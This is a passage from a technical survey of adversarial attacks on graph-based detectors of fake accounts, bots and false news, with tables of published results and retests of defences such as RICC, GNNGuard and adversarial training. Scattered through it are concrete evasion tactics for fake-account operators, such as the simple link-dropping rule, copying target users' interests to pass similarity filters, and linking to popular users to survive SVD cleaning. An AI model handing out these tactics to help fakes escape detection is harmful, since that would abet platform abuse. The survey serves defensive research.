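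In the smoothing example with ten new accounts, raising the number of links per account from 5 to 155 lowers q from 0.91 to 0.37, which makes a certificate impossible. With 155 links per account, a certificate could cover at most six new accounts, and only if the vote were almost unanimous. A poisoning budget of 25 or 30 changed links is less than a fifth of the number of links that an average fake account on Renren obtained.

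Grouping by sender removes the limit on links per account but still limits the number of accounts. Renren's second-largest group of fakes had 631 accounts, so a certificate against poisoning by all of them would need at least 1,262 sender groups, each with its own classifier. Certifying predictions is easier once the model is trained, because in a two-layer GNN only fakes within two links of an account can affect its prediction. Users whom Renren's largest group of fakes reached had about 1.5 links to its members on average. For a user with dozens of real friends, a certificate against a few fake ones is realistic, and it could guarantee that these fakes won't get the account flagged.

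Certifying that the detector will keep flagging a fake is much harder. The average fake in that group had only four fake friends. If its profile looks real and its links to other fakes are the only evidence against it, the d/2 limit allows at most two changes.

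## Attack experiments on detectors of fake accounts, bots and false news

Certificates cover only small numbers of changes, and operators of fake accounts can often make more. To test detectors against these larger attacks, researchers take a social graph with labelled fakes, simulate an attacker who changes some of the links, and count how many fakes the detector then misses.

### Hiding fakes from collective classification

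*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) attacks a simplified form of belief propagation that SybilSCAR also uses. The detector gives every account a score and classifies accounts with negative scores as real. Accounts known to be fake start at 0.5, accounts known to be real at −0.5, and all others at 0. In each round, an account's new score is its starting score plus 0.01 times the sum of its neighbours' scores.

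In Wang and Gong's experiments, the attacker wants 100 of its fake accounts to pass as real and may add or drop up to 20 links at each. In the main tests, it knows the whole graph, the known labels and the detector's settings. Finding the lowest-cost set of changes that hides every target is too hard to do exactly, so Wang and Gong use an approximation. They tried equal costs for all changes, random costs between 1 and 10, and costs that depend on who is at the other end of the link. In the last case, changing a link between two fakes costs 1, changing a link to one of 100 real accounts that the attacker has taken over costs 10, and changing a link to any other real user costs 100.

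Three of the four graphs came from Facebook friendships, Enron emails and the review site Epinions, and had between 4,039 and 75,877 real accounts. They contained no fake accounts, so Wang and Gong copied each network, labelled every account in the copy as fake, and added 10,000 random links between the real and fake accounts. The fourth graph had 21 million Twitter users, linked if they followed each other. The 145,183 accounts that Twitter had suspended counted as fake.

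Before the attack, the detector caught every target. The table shows the false negative rate among the targets afterwards, with ranges for three ways of choosing them:

| Data | Random changes | Simple rule | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, costs by kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.02–0.04 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.78–0.96 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Enron | 0.02–0.06 | 0.47–0.76 | 1.00 | 0.89–0.92 |
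| Epinions | 0.02–0.03 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Twitter | 0.01–0.02 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.82–0.85 |

Random changes hardly helped the attacker, just as random changes to features did little in Torkamani and Lowd's tests. The simple rule did far more damage without using any knowledge of the detector. Each target drops up to 20 of its links to other fakes and, if it has fewer than 20 such links, adds links to random real users to make up the difference.

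Raising the attacker's cost of linking to real users did little to protect the detector. The reported total costs imply that at most about 14% of the changes were links to real users outside the attacker's control. The rest were between fake accounts or involved the 100 accounts that the attacker had taken over. On Twitter, the attacker therefore hid more than 80 of its 100 targets while adding links to fewer than 400 real accounts. This supports Bressan and colleagues' choice to limit the number of accounts reached.

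Although the attack was not designed to harm real users, it raised the share of real accounts that the detector flagged from at most 1% to between 3% and 11% on the three copied networks with equal costs. Half of the accounts in those networks are fake. On a platform where only 1% are fake, a detector that flagged 10% of real users would flag about ten of them for every fake account it caught, even if it caught all the fakes.

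### Attackers who know less, and other detectors

The attack worked without full knowledge of the network or the detector's settings. On Epinions, an attacker who could see only 20% of the real accounts did nearly as well as one who saw the whole network. An attacker who assumed a link weight of 0.5, when the detector used 0.01, still hid 88% of their targets.

Links chosen to fool one detector often fooled others too. In one test on the Facebook graph, Wang and Gong's optimised changes raised the false negative rate from at most 0.03 to 0.92 or 0.93 for three other collective classifiers, including one that learns a separate weight for each link. A standard GNN's rate rose less, from 0.05 to 0.54. Nettack, which targets GNNs, raised that GNN's rate to 0.64 but the collective classifiers' rates only to between 0.13 and 0.33. A platform that ran both kinds of detector would still have caught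 at least 46% of Wang and Gong's targets, but it would also have had both detectors' false alarms.

Nettack took nine hours on this graph of about 8,000 accounts, while Wang and Gong's attack took ten seconds. Nettack was too slow for their other three graphs. Attacks on GNNs have since become faster, so this comparison is weak evidence of how hard a GNN would be to attack today.

### RICC and the instability of manipulated scores

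Shin, Lee and Son (2023) propose *RICC*, a defence against this kind of attack. They noticed that an efficient attacker links its fakes to the real accounts whose labels the detector knows. This is efficient because, in Wang and Gong's settings, a link to a known real account lowers a fake's score by 0.005 in the first round, while a link to an unlabelled real account with one known real friend lowers it by only 0.00005, a round later. But if the detector starts from a different set of known accounts, most of the attacker's links lose their effect and the fake's score rises again. An ordinary account's score depends less on which labels the detector uses.

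RICC uses this difference in repeated rounds:

1. It computes scores from the original labels and predicts a label for every account.
2. It draws a random sample of accounts, half predicted real and half predicted fake, and treats those predictions as known labels.
3. It computes a second set of scores from this sample alone.
4. It moves the starting score of each unlabelled account a little in the direction of the second result.

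After up to 3,000 rounds, the two sets of scores nearly agree for the manipulated accounts. The method needs no additional human checks because the samples use the detector's own predictions.

Shin and colleagues tested RICC with 100 targets and up to 30 changed links for each. They used the Enron and Facebook networks, the large Twitter network and a smaller one with about 8,000 accounts:

| Data | False negative rate, SybilSCAR | False negative rate, RICC | AUC, SybilSCAR | AUC, RICC |
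|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Facebook | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Twitter, small | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Twitter, large | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The false negative rates cover only the 100 targets, while the AUC covers all labelled accounts. On the large Twitter network, RICC found nearly all the targets, but its AUC was barely higher than SybilSCAR's (0.7388 against 0.7371). This is expected because the targets are a tiny fraction of the fakes there.

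The AUC of 0.74 also suggests that the detector may have caught the targets only by flagging many real accounts. A detector that catches every fake at some threshold has an AUC of at least one minus the share of real accounts it flags, so with an AUC of 0.74 it must flag at least 26% of them. RICC also caught 99% of the targets on this network when the attacker picked them at random. Either those targets were easier to catch than most fakes, or the detector flagged about a quarter of all real users, which no platform could act on. The same doubt applies to Wang and Gong's Twitter result, where the detector caught every target before the attack. If it did so by flagging too many real users, part of the damage would be to a detector that was already unusable at its threshold.

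RICC also withstood an attack by Xu, Du and Zeng that adds new accounts without changing existing links. With up to 60 new accounts and 70 links for each, SybilSCAR missed between 88% and 100% of the targets and RICC missed none. RICC did worse on the small Facebook network when the attacker changed links and chose targets that were connected to each other. It typically missed 88% of them, because it sampled some hidden fakes as "real" and spread their false labels. With different settings it missed none, but Shin and colleagues chose those settings after seeing the failure. RICC also stopped working on this network once the attacker changed more than 70 links per target.

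A more basic limit is that RICC looks for traces of an attacker who exploited particular labels. The attacks in these tests were designed against the older kind of detector, not RICC. A fake account like those on Renren has many real users as friends, but its links are not especially concentrated on labelled accounts. Its score would be wrong but stable, so RICC would be unlikely to correct it.

On the small Twitter network, a GNN with a general-purpose defence had an AUC of 0.98 against the attack on existing links, compared with 0.89 for RICC. Shin and colleagues found that even a GNN trained directly on the manipulated graph ranked accounts better than RICC did. However, the defended GNN took 4.9 hours on that network, compared with 0.4 hours for RICC.

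### Trust as a filter for a GNN

Sun, Yang and Dai (2020), in *TrustGCN*, used better data about fake accounts, namely friend requests from the Peking University part of Renren. The data covered about 60,000 users, 2.2 million accepted requests, 0.4 million refused ones and 5,500 fakes that Renren's security team had found. They simulated three kinds of manipulation: fakes accepting each other's requests, fakes refusing other fakes to look selective, and a few compromised real users accepting requests from fakes. An ordinary GNN became much less accurate under all three, and the compromised users did the most damage.

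TrustGCN first spreads trust and distrust from known real accounts along accepted and refused friend requests, for only four rounds. A GNN then combines each account's features with those of its neighbours, giving trusted neighbours more weight. TrustGCN lost far less accuracy than the ordinary GNN in all three tests. It assumes that real users refuse requests from fake accounts more often than they accept them. This was true on Renren, but would fail for an operator who used mutual friends to get most requests accepted.

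### Bots that attack a GNN they cannot see

*ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who controls 200 accounts and doesn't know how the platform's bot detector works. Of these accounts, 100 are simple bots and 50 are more active bots with fuller profiles. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data, generates the features of the other 50 from those of existing users. The attacker can see posts, profiles, friendships and some labels, but can't delete links. It trains its own graph neural network as a stand-in for the unknown detector and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide which of its accounts should link to which targets.

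The researchers tested six kinds of GNN on four bot data sets. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a trivial rule that puts every account in the larger class, calculated from the number of labelled bots and humans:

| Data | Links added | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Trivial rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 9,100 | 72.7–85.5 | 54.1–84.0 | 55.7 |
| MGTAB-Large | 9,300 | 81.8–86.5 | 70.8–84.6 | 73.1 |
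| Cresci-15 | 2,100 | 91.8–95.1 | 45.2–63.2 | 63.2 |
| MGTAB | 6,000 | 72.4–85.7 | 72.2–83.4 | 73.1 |

A drop of about ten points on MGTAB-Large left five of the six detectors no more accurate than calling everybody human. On MGTAB, two detectors barely got worse because they had been no better than this rule to begin with.

GraphSAGE, a GNN that uses only a sample of each account's neighbours, was the exception on both large networks. It lost less than two points, and Yang and colleagues suggest that sampling skipped most of the few added links. On Cresci-15, where the attacker added links equal to 15% of the existing ones, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 56.6%.

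Where the links were placed mattered more than how many there were. On TwiBot-20, adding the same number of links at random lowered no detector's accuracy by more than two points. The AI-generated profiles seem to have mattered less on that dataset. The attack lowered one GNN's accuracy from 85.5% to 59.5% with only the simple automated accounts, and to 54.1% with all three kinds of account.

The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. On the two smaller networks, the first set of runs showed drops of 29 to 49 points for Cresci-15 and less than seven for MGTAB, but in a second set, a version of the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points on both. One detector's accuracy on MGTAB before any attack was 73% in one set of runs and 84% in the other.

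Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the detectors made. The attacker gets the same reward for making a human look like a bot as for hiding a bot, so some of the lost accuracy may come from real users whom the detector now flags. Most bot operators would gain nothing from that. The experiments attacked only detectors trained on the clean network and tested no mitigation, so it remains unknown whether retraining on the manipulated network would restore the lost accuracy.

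### Sharing true and false stories

Detectors of false news often use a graph that links stories to the accounts that shared them. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) attacked GNN detectors of this kind by having controlled accounts share selected stories. As in RoBCtrl, several agents used reinforcement learning to choose which links to add. The agents represented bots, accounts run partly by humans, and paid crowd workers, each with its own costs, budget and influence. The attack substantially weakened the detectors on two real-world datasets of news stories and the accounts that shared them.

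Letting the attacker choose links freely is much more realistic for shares of news stories than for friendships, because nobody has to approve a share. An operator can connect any of its accounts to any public story within seconds. It can't remove other people's shares, but it can outnumber them if a story has few. A detector that judges stories by who shared them is therefore most vulnerable soon after publication, when there are few genuine shares and a decision would help the platform most.

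An attacker can also make an accurate story look false. If a detector has learned that certain accounts usually spread false stories, their operator can have them share the accurate one. Yu and colleagues' model of how messages spread does not cover this attack, because its attacker only wants malicious content to reach more people.

### One new account, or a few

Recent papers on node injection often cite fake accounts as their motive but test the attacks on other data. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026), the attacker adds one node with one link for each target. The attacker doesn't know the GNN's internals but can query it repeatedly and see its confidence score for each class. On PubMed, a citation network, the attack made the GNN misclassify close to 94% of the targets.

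This is an alarming figure for such a small attack, but the test is a poor guide to social platforms for two reasons. Nodes in PubMed average only 4.5 links, so one new neighbour has a large influence, whereas users in the Facebook network above average 44. The attacker also receives a numerical score after each attempt, but a platform normally reveals at most whether it has suspended an account, and the account's operator may wait days to find out.

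The attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) needs only one query, but that query must return the GNN's output for every node in the graph. The attack then calculates which links from new nodes would change those outputs the most. In the theorem behind it, links can have any numerical weight, and a new node generally links to almost every existing one. A new account on a social platform can't form weak links to everyone. Kohli and Sikdar note that filtering the input can prevent the worst effects, and limiting the number or strength of a new account's links would be one such filter.

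### Would real users accept the links?

The copied networks in the tests by Wang and Gong and by Shin and colleagues favour the detector before the attack begins. On the Facebook graph, a fake initially has on average 44 fake friends and about 2.5 real ones. In Renren's largest group, fakes had 4 fake friends and 155 real ones. The simulated attacker uses careful optimisation to move its accounts part of the way towards the mix of friends that fake-account operators on Renren had already achieved with ordinary commercial software. The experiments may therefore overstate how much skill an attack requires, and the perfect detection before the attack is weak evidence that the detectors would catch real fakes.

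The large Twitter network is closer to Renren in this respect. It has 18 million attack links, or about 124 per suspended account, though a few very popular accounts may have many of them. Its labels are less reliable, because "fake" means Twitter suspended the account and "real" means only that it was still active.

Sun and colleagues let compromised users refuse some requests from fake accounts, but in the optimised attacks on friendship networks no real user refuses. Wang and Gong set a high price for links to real users, but they assume that anyone will accept at that price. In the Facebook field experiment, about one stranger in five accepted a request, so an attacker who needed links to 20 particular strangers would get about four. The attacker could replace the others with users who do accept, but these would not be the users the optimisation had chosen.

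The simple rule in Wang and Gong's tests is probably a better guide than the optimised attack to what such an operator could achieve. It doesn't need the consent of any particular person, or of anyone at all for fakes with at least 20 fake friends, and it still hid 31% to 76% of the targets. The optimised attack's results are closer to what an operator could achieve with many hijacked accounts, because those accounts accept every request.

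Whether a target accepts a link matters less on platforms where people can follow each other freely. RoBCtrl's attacker links accounts it controls to its targets, and on Twitter it could do this without asking. But sparse data probably exaggerates the effect of those links. TwiBot-20 has slightly fewer links than accounts, so an account has about two links on average, and a handful of added links can outnumber all the target's other links that the detector sees. A platform has the complete list of follows and the direction of each, so it could give less weight to the follows an account receives from strangers than to the follows it makes itself.

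All the bot and fake-account data sets in these experiments also predate the botnet Yang and Menczer found, which used ChatGPT to generate text. If text has since become less useful for detection, attacks on links may do more harm now than in these tests.

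## Retests of defences by attackers who know them

Shin and colleagues tested RICC only against attacks that others had designed for an older kind of detector. Defences for GNNs have often done much worse than in the papers that introduced them when tested against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

Many of these defences respond to two attacks, Nettack (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) and Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019). Nettack usually targets one node and repeatedly makes the change that most harms a simplified GNN's prediction for that node. Metattack poisons the graph before training, and estimates how each change would affect the finished model by tracing its effect through training. Both tend to add links between dissimilar nodes, and several defences look for such links.

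### How the defences work

Jaccard-GCN removes links between dissimilar nodes before the graph reaches the GNN. Suppose two accounts list six interests each and share two of them. Together they list ten different interests, so their similarity is 2/10, and the filter removes the link if its threshold is higher than that. GNNGuard filters links inside the GNN. At each layer, it compares the numbers that describe the two linked nodes, removes the link if their similarity is below 0.1, and otherwise gives more weight to links between more similar nodes. Someone running fake accounts could get past either filter by copying the interests of the users they want those accounts to befriend.

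SVD-GCN cleans the whole graph at once. It writes the graph as a table with a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever two nodes have a link. It then uses singular value decomposition to split the table into simple patterns and keeps only the few that explain most of it. Most links in a tight community with hundreds of links survive because together they form a strong pattern, while a lone link between two poorly connected nodes in different communities fits none of the strong patterns and largely disappears. ProGNN learns a cleaned graph while it trains the GNN. It favours a graph that stays close to the original, has few links and a simple structure, and joins similar nodes.

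Robust aggregation changes how a GNN combines the values of a node's neighbours. If five neighbours have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, their average is 5 but their median is 1, so a single extreme neighbour has little influence on it. Soft-Median-GDC uses a smooth version of this idea, giving neighbours less weight the further they are from the median.

A median protects only while the attacker's links are in the minority. When a fake account in the toy detector has two fake friends and two real ones, the average is 0.58 and the median is 0.9, so the median is closer to the truth. With four real friends instead of two, the average drops to 0.44 and the median to 0.1, so the median is further from the truth. On Renren, most fake accounts had far more real friends than fake ones.

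Two other defences rely on randomness. RGCN describes each node by a range of likely values and gives less weight to uncertain ones. GRAND deletes the features of randomly chosen nodes during training and rewards the model for making the same predictions whichever features are missing.

In adversarial training, a simulated attacker changes graphs to harm the GNN, which then trains on them. This applies Torkamani and Lowd's minimax approach to GNNs, but without their guarantee, because the simulated attacker may fail to find the worst change.

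### What a fixed attack measures

In the usual test, researchers attack an undefended GNN and then give the altered graph to the defended one. Suppose the attack changes ten links, and eight of them are new links between dissimilar nodes. A similarity filter removes those eight, so the defended GNN faces only two changes, although the researchers report a budget of ten. An attacker who knows about the filter would choose ten changes that the filter leaves in place.

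*GPromptShield* (2026) says this weakness is common to defences that use one property to tell false links from genuine ones, because an attacker can choose false links that pass that test. One proposed remedy is to train a detector on many examples of adversarial links instead of choosing the property by hand, but the detector then depends on which attacks produced the examples.

The usual test remains common, according to *RGDM* (2026). The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues suggests that such tests can reveal little. It included a naive attack that picks links using only the nodes' features and numbers of links. This attack ranked last of seven on undefended models of three citation networks, but did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models of the same networks. The six more elaborate attacks had lost much of their advantage, probably because their designers had optimised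 them against a different model.

### Seven defences retested

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by type and retested seven, usually the most cited of each type. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they could not pick the weakest. Their attacker knows everything about the model and the data. They adapted the attacks to each defence, but always measured the result on the complete defence:

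| Defence | Main adaptation of the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | consider only links that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | prefer links that would survive the cleaning |
| ProGNN | plan against several models trained from different random starts |
| GNNGuard | ignore the cut-off while searching, to see what blocked links would do |
| RGCN | almost none, since standard attacks work directly |
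| GRAND | keep the random deletions the same throughout the search |
| Soft-Median-GDC | compare each node with all others, to judge links that do not exist yet |

A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and one on SVD-GCN about three days.

The tests used two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,485 nodes) and CiteSeer (2,110 nodes). Attacks on the whole test set changed up to 15% of all links, and attacks on single nodes changed up to twice as many links as the node had. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence to do as well as possible against adaptive attacks, which makes their results more convincing.

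The researchers summarised robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, the score is 0 for a model no better than a profile-only classifier and 100 for one that never makes a mistake. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with fixed attacks, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 30. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GNN tuned in the same way, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

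Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. Adding links to nodes that already had many worked best, because such links fit the strong patterns that SVD-GCN preserves when it cleans the graph. Operators of fake accounts on social platforms already seek out popular users, so they may get past this defence without knowing that it exists.

Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. The attacker in these tests could also delete links between real users, which operators of fake accounts normally can't do. The results therefore exaggerate the danger to real users more than the danger that fake accounts will escape detection.

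Few operators know a platform's model in full, but they may not need to. Mujkanovic and colleagues altered graphs to beat each defence, then tested the other defences on them. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a defence did the most damage to it, but attacks designed for ProGNN also worked well on many other defences. The researchers recommend these graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails is not robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it. SVD-GCN, for example, would have passed part of the test without the graphs designed to break it.

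### Adversarial training and the stored graph

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because its reported gains seemed to come from other techniques. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, traced this to a flaw in earlier tests, which had included the test nodes and their original links in the training graph. A defender could store a copy of that graph, discard any altered graph that arrived later and make every prediction from the copy. Attacks on the links after training would then change no predictions, even though the model had not learned to resist them.

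Trained models can do something similar without an explicit copy. Earlier work had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those predictions. The unlabelled nodes included the test nodes, so the second model learned labels for them that the first had predicted from the clean graph. Most of the robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training without it sometimes made a GNN less robust. A more flexible GNN trained with both was almost perfectly robust on Cora because it had in effect memorised which label went with each node's features.

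A platform can store yesterday's graph and compare it with today's to find new links. But the stored graph has no information about accounts that joined today, which are the ones a fake-account detector most needs to classify.

Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with a tenth of the nodes missing from the training graph. They used the flexible GNN, which learns how much weight to give to a node's own features, its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on. In one version of the attack, the attacker could change at most half as many links at any node as the node had, and in the other there was no such limit. The table compares the accuracy (in percent) of an ordinary GNN with that of the flexible GNN after adversarial training. Ranges show separate training runs for the two attacks:

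| Data | Model | No attack | Attack with limit per node | Attack without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | ordinary | 82.5 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Cora-ML | adversarially trained | 82.5–83.3 | 74.4 | 69.0 |
| CiteSeer | ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| CiteSeer | adversarially trained | 72.6–73.7 | 70.1 | 64.3 |
| PubMed | ordinary | 77.4 | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| PubMed | adversarially trained | 80.4–80.5 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
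| WikiCS | ordinary | 74.6–75.1 | 35.4 | 30.2 |
| WikiCS | adversarially trained | 73.2–73.3 | 62.8 | 54.1 |

These were adaptive attacks, so adversarial training seems to provide real protection, and it reduced accuracy little or not at all. On CiteSeer it also beat a version of the Soft-Median defence. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Under the limited attack on CiteSeer, adversarial training raised the ordinary GNN's accuracy only from 45.3% to about 56%, because that GNN combines neighbours in a fixed way and can't learn to rely on them less. This may also explain why adversarial training did not protect the GNN in Zhou and Vorobeychik's tests.

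The paper's 25% budget was fairly small, because it was a quarter of half the test nodes' total number of links, or about 0.7 changes per test node on Cora-ML. The limit per node also ruled out any change at a node with only one link, so the last column is the harder test.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining accuracy came from links. On Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, the profile-only classifiers in the tests of poisoning certificates were about as accurate as the adversarially trained models under the limited attack. Those classifiers had more training labels, so the comparison isn't exact. But when Gosch and colleagues trained their GNN on a small friendship network without limiting how many links the simulated attacker could change at each node, it learned to ignore the links almost entirely. Training against too strong an attacker can therefore make a model discard the evidence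 that the platform wanted to protect.

### Stronger attacks and newer models

The attacks in that table may not be the strongest possible. They use gradients, which estimate how the model's errors would change if a link became slightly stronger or weaker. These estimates can mislead because real links are either present or absent, and two changes together can have the opposite effect from each change alone. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) avoids gradients. Its attack starts with many random lists of links to change and tries each list on the model. It then combines parts of the most damaging lists, makes a few random alterations and repeats. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

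The accuracy figures for adversarially trained models are therefore probably somewhat too high. The search runs the model on every list it tries, which is easy for a platform testing its own detector but unrealistic for an outside operator. The search also improves with more computing time, so such a test cannot fully establish how robust a model is.

Graph transformers, a newer family of models, let every node draw on all other nodes, not just its neighbours. Standard attacks could not work on them directly because some of their inputs, such as the number of steps between two nodes, change in jumps. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replaced these inputs with smooth approximations during the attack and tested five such models. Two of the data sets contain true and false news stories, each with the tree of users who retweeted it. In these,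 the attacker added real users from other trees as retweeters.

Changing 2% of the links could halve a model's accuracy. The average retweet tree had 58 nodes in one data set and 131 in the other, so 2% is about one extra retweet in the first and two or three in the second. Some transformers were less robust than an ordinary GNN. One transformer, SAN, held up surprisingly well, but its result is less certain than the others because, on a different data set, changes planned against an ordinary GNN hurt SAN more than the attack designed for it did. The smooth approximation used in that attack may work poorly on SAN.

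Adversarial training again helped the more flexible model, Graphormer. It was among the least robust of the five before this training, but afterwards it was far more robust than an ordinary GNN trained the same way, which hardly benefited. The result held for both news data sets, though the smaller one has only 314 stories, about 63 of them for training.

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on three citation networks. With one changed link per target, it misclassified an average of 5.0% of targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. On two networks where neighbours usually belong to different classes, a defence called RUNG kept most error rates under evasion at around 2%, but poisoning succeeded against 6% to 21% of targets. On one of those two networks, GNNGuard had an error rate of zero because it removed every link and the benchmark counts only targets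 that a model classified correctly before the attack.

These results do not contradict the earlier retest, in which GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept an advantage. Ngo and colleagues deliberately studied attackers who don't know the defence, and left out attacks tailored to it. They also ran one standard attack directly on the defended models, which made little difference. But a standard attack may not detect the effect a link would have if the filter weren't blocking it, and overcoming this problem was part of the earlier retest. GNNGuard may therefore help against an operator who hasn't considered it, but there is no good evidence that it would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

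*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) tested another robust-aggregation defence, MedianGCN, on four networks whose nodes have text. MedianGCN was more stable than ordinary GNNs but did much worse than the paper's own model. That model looks up relevant nodes elsewhere in the graph and was 56.7% to 84.5% accurate under attack. The only attack in this test targets models that rely on neighbours. An attacker who knew about the lookup could instead create accounts for the model to find.

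*RGDM* proposes a defence that adds artificial graph structures to the training data of an existing defence, SG-GSR. The paper tests this method against an adaptive attacker who changes the graph after these additions. SG-GSR was still significantly more robust with the additions than without them on every data set. *RGDM* presents this as evidence about the tested attacks at one fixed budget, not as a guarantee like those of certified defences.

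### Models that read text

Many newer models use a language model to turn each node's text into features for a GNN. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* found that rewriting texts damaged such models less than changing links did, because the features of different classes stayed well separated. In *TrustGLM* (2025), which tested models built around a language model, text attacks did more harm, especially to models that relied heavily on text. GraphTranslator uses links more and was more resistant, but one text attack still succeeded against it on 24% of targets in Cora and 15% in a network of products. Changing links did more harm to models that relied more on links.

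The operator of a fake account can change both its text and its links. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) tested a combined attack called BadGraph. On one data set, an ordinary GNN's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.2% when the attacker changed only text, to 78.7% with only links, and to 71.3% with both. The combined attack lowered accuracy by 14 points, while the two separate losses add up to 8. The accuracy of RGCN, one of the seven defences in the earlier retest, fell from 86.7% to 70.9%, slightly below the undefended GNN's. Tests that change only links may therefore miss much of the risk.

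### When a changed prediction is not a mistake

All these tests count a changed prediction as an error, on the assumption that the attack has not changed the correct answer, but it may have. If a physics paper loses all its citations to physics and gains as many to biology, a classifier that now labels it biology may be right. A person can check whether an altered image still shows the same thing, but nobody can inspect a large graph this way.

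Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied this problem on artificial graphs. They knew the rule that had generated each graph, so they could calculate every node's most likely class. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about as many links per node as in Cora. The researchers linked test nodes to nodes of the other class, and counted how often the most likely class changed:

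| Best accuracy from features alone | 1 new link | 2 new links | 4 new links | 2 more than the node already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 83.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
| 97.5% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 24.8% |

A model is called over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. In one setting, where features alone gave an accuracy of 59%, about 30% of an ordinary GNN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Adding label propagation, which spreads known labels along links, cut this share to about 21% without reducing the model's accuracy.

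Some of the damage in the retest by Mujkanovic and colleagues may therefore not be real, since their attacks on single nodes could replace all of a node's links. The comparison between defended and undefended models is safer, because the objection applies to both. Gosch and colleagues found that, on the artificial graphs, models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the ranking accounted for changes in the most likely class. The order could differ under weak attacks, which is another reason to distrust tests with fixed attacks.

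The objection is weaker for fake accounts. Whether an account is fake depends on who runs it and why, so a fake that gains 155 real friends is still a fake. Even in the artificial graphs, the rule draws a node's class before its links, so the new links change the evidence about the class, not the class. A detector that then labels the account real is wrong, though the best possible classifier might make the same mistake from the same links and profile. Better training can help a GNN that uses the available evidence badly, but it can't make up for evidence that the account's operator has removed.

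When someone hijacks an account, its label changes but its profile and old links stay the same. A model that has learned to disregard a few new links may therefore still treat the account as real. Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence, because new links to known fakes then count directly against the account. This works only if the hijacker links the account to others that the platform has already identified as fake.

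## Detectors run inside social platforms

Researchers simulated the attackers in all these retests. A few social networks have run graph-based detectors on their own users' accounts. There, real attackers control the fake accounts, and staff can check private data before deciding whether an account is fake.

### Two trials at Tuenti

SybilRank ranks accounts by the trust that reaches them from verified users. In August 2011, Tuenti ran it on its complete graph of 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake. Further up the list, Cao and colleagues inspected a random 100 out of every 50,000 accounts, and they estimated that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. By comparison, about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected because of user reports were fake.

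The 90% is an estimate from a sample of about 400 accounts, with a sampling error of around three percentage points. The researchers calculated that staff could review all 200,000 accounts in 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take 10,300 hours. Both times assume that staff spend only about ten seconds on each account.

Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed. Conditions for detection were also better on Tuenti than on Renren. People could join only by invitation, so a new fake had at least a link to its inviter, and many fakes were densely linked to each other.

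*Íntegro* describes the second trial, which compared SybilRank with Integro, a detector that gives less weight to the links of likely victims. Both ranked several million accounts that were active in February 2014. Integro's victim classifier was trained on 60,000 users who had received requests from fakes, and had an AUC of 0.76. Analysts again checked random samples of 100 accounts. Among the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts, 95% were fake in Integro's list and 43% in SybilRank's.

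SybilRank did much worse than it had in 2011, probably in part because the researchers in 2011 removed the links of accounts with extremely many friends and included dormant accounts. This time it ranked some well-connected fakes hundreds of thousands of places from the bottom. Some had more than 500 friends, while the average user had 254. Integro ranked most fakes much lower. Its designers ran the comparison, but a gap of 52 points is far too large to be sampling error.

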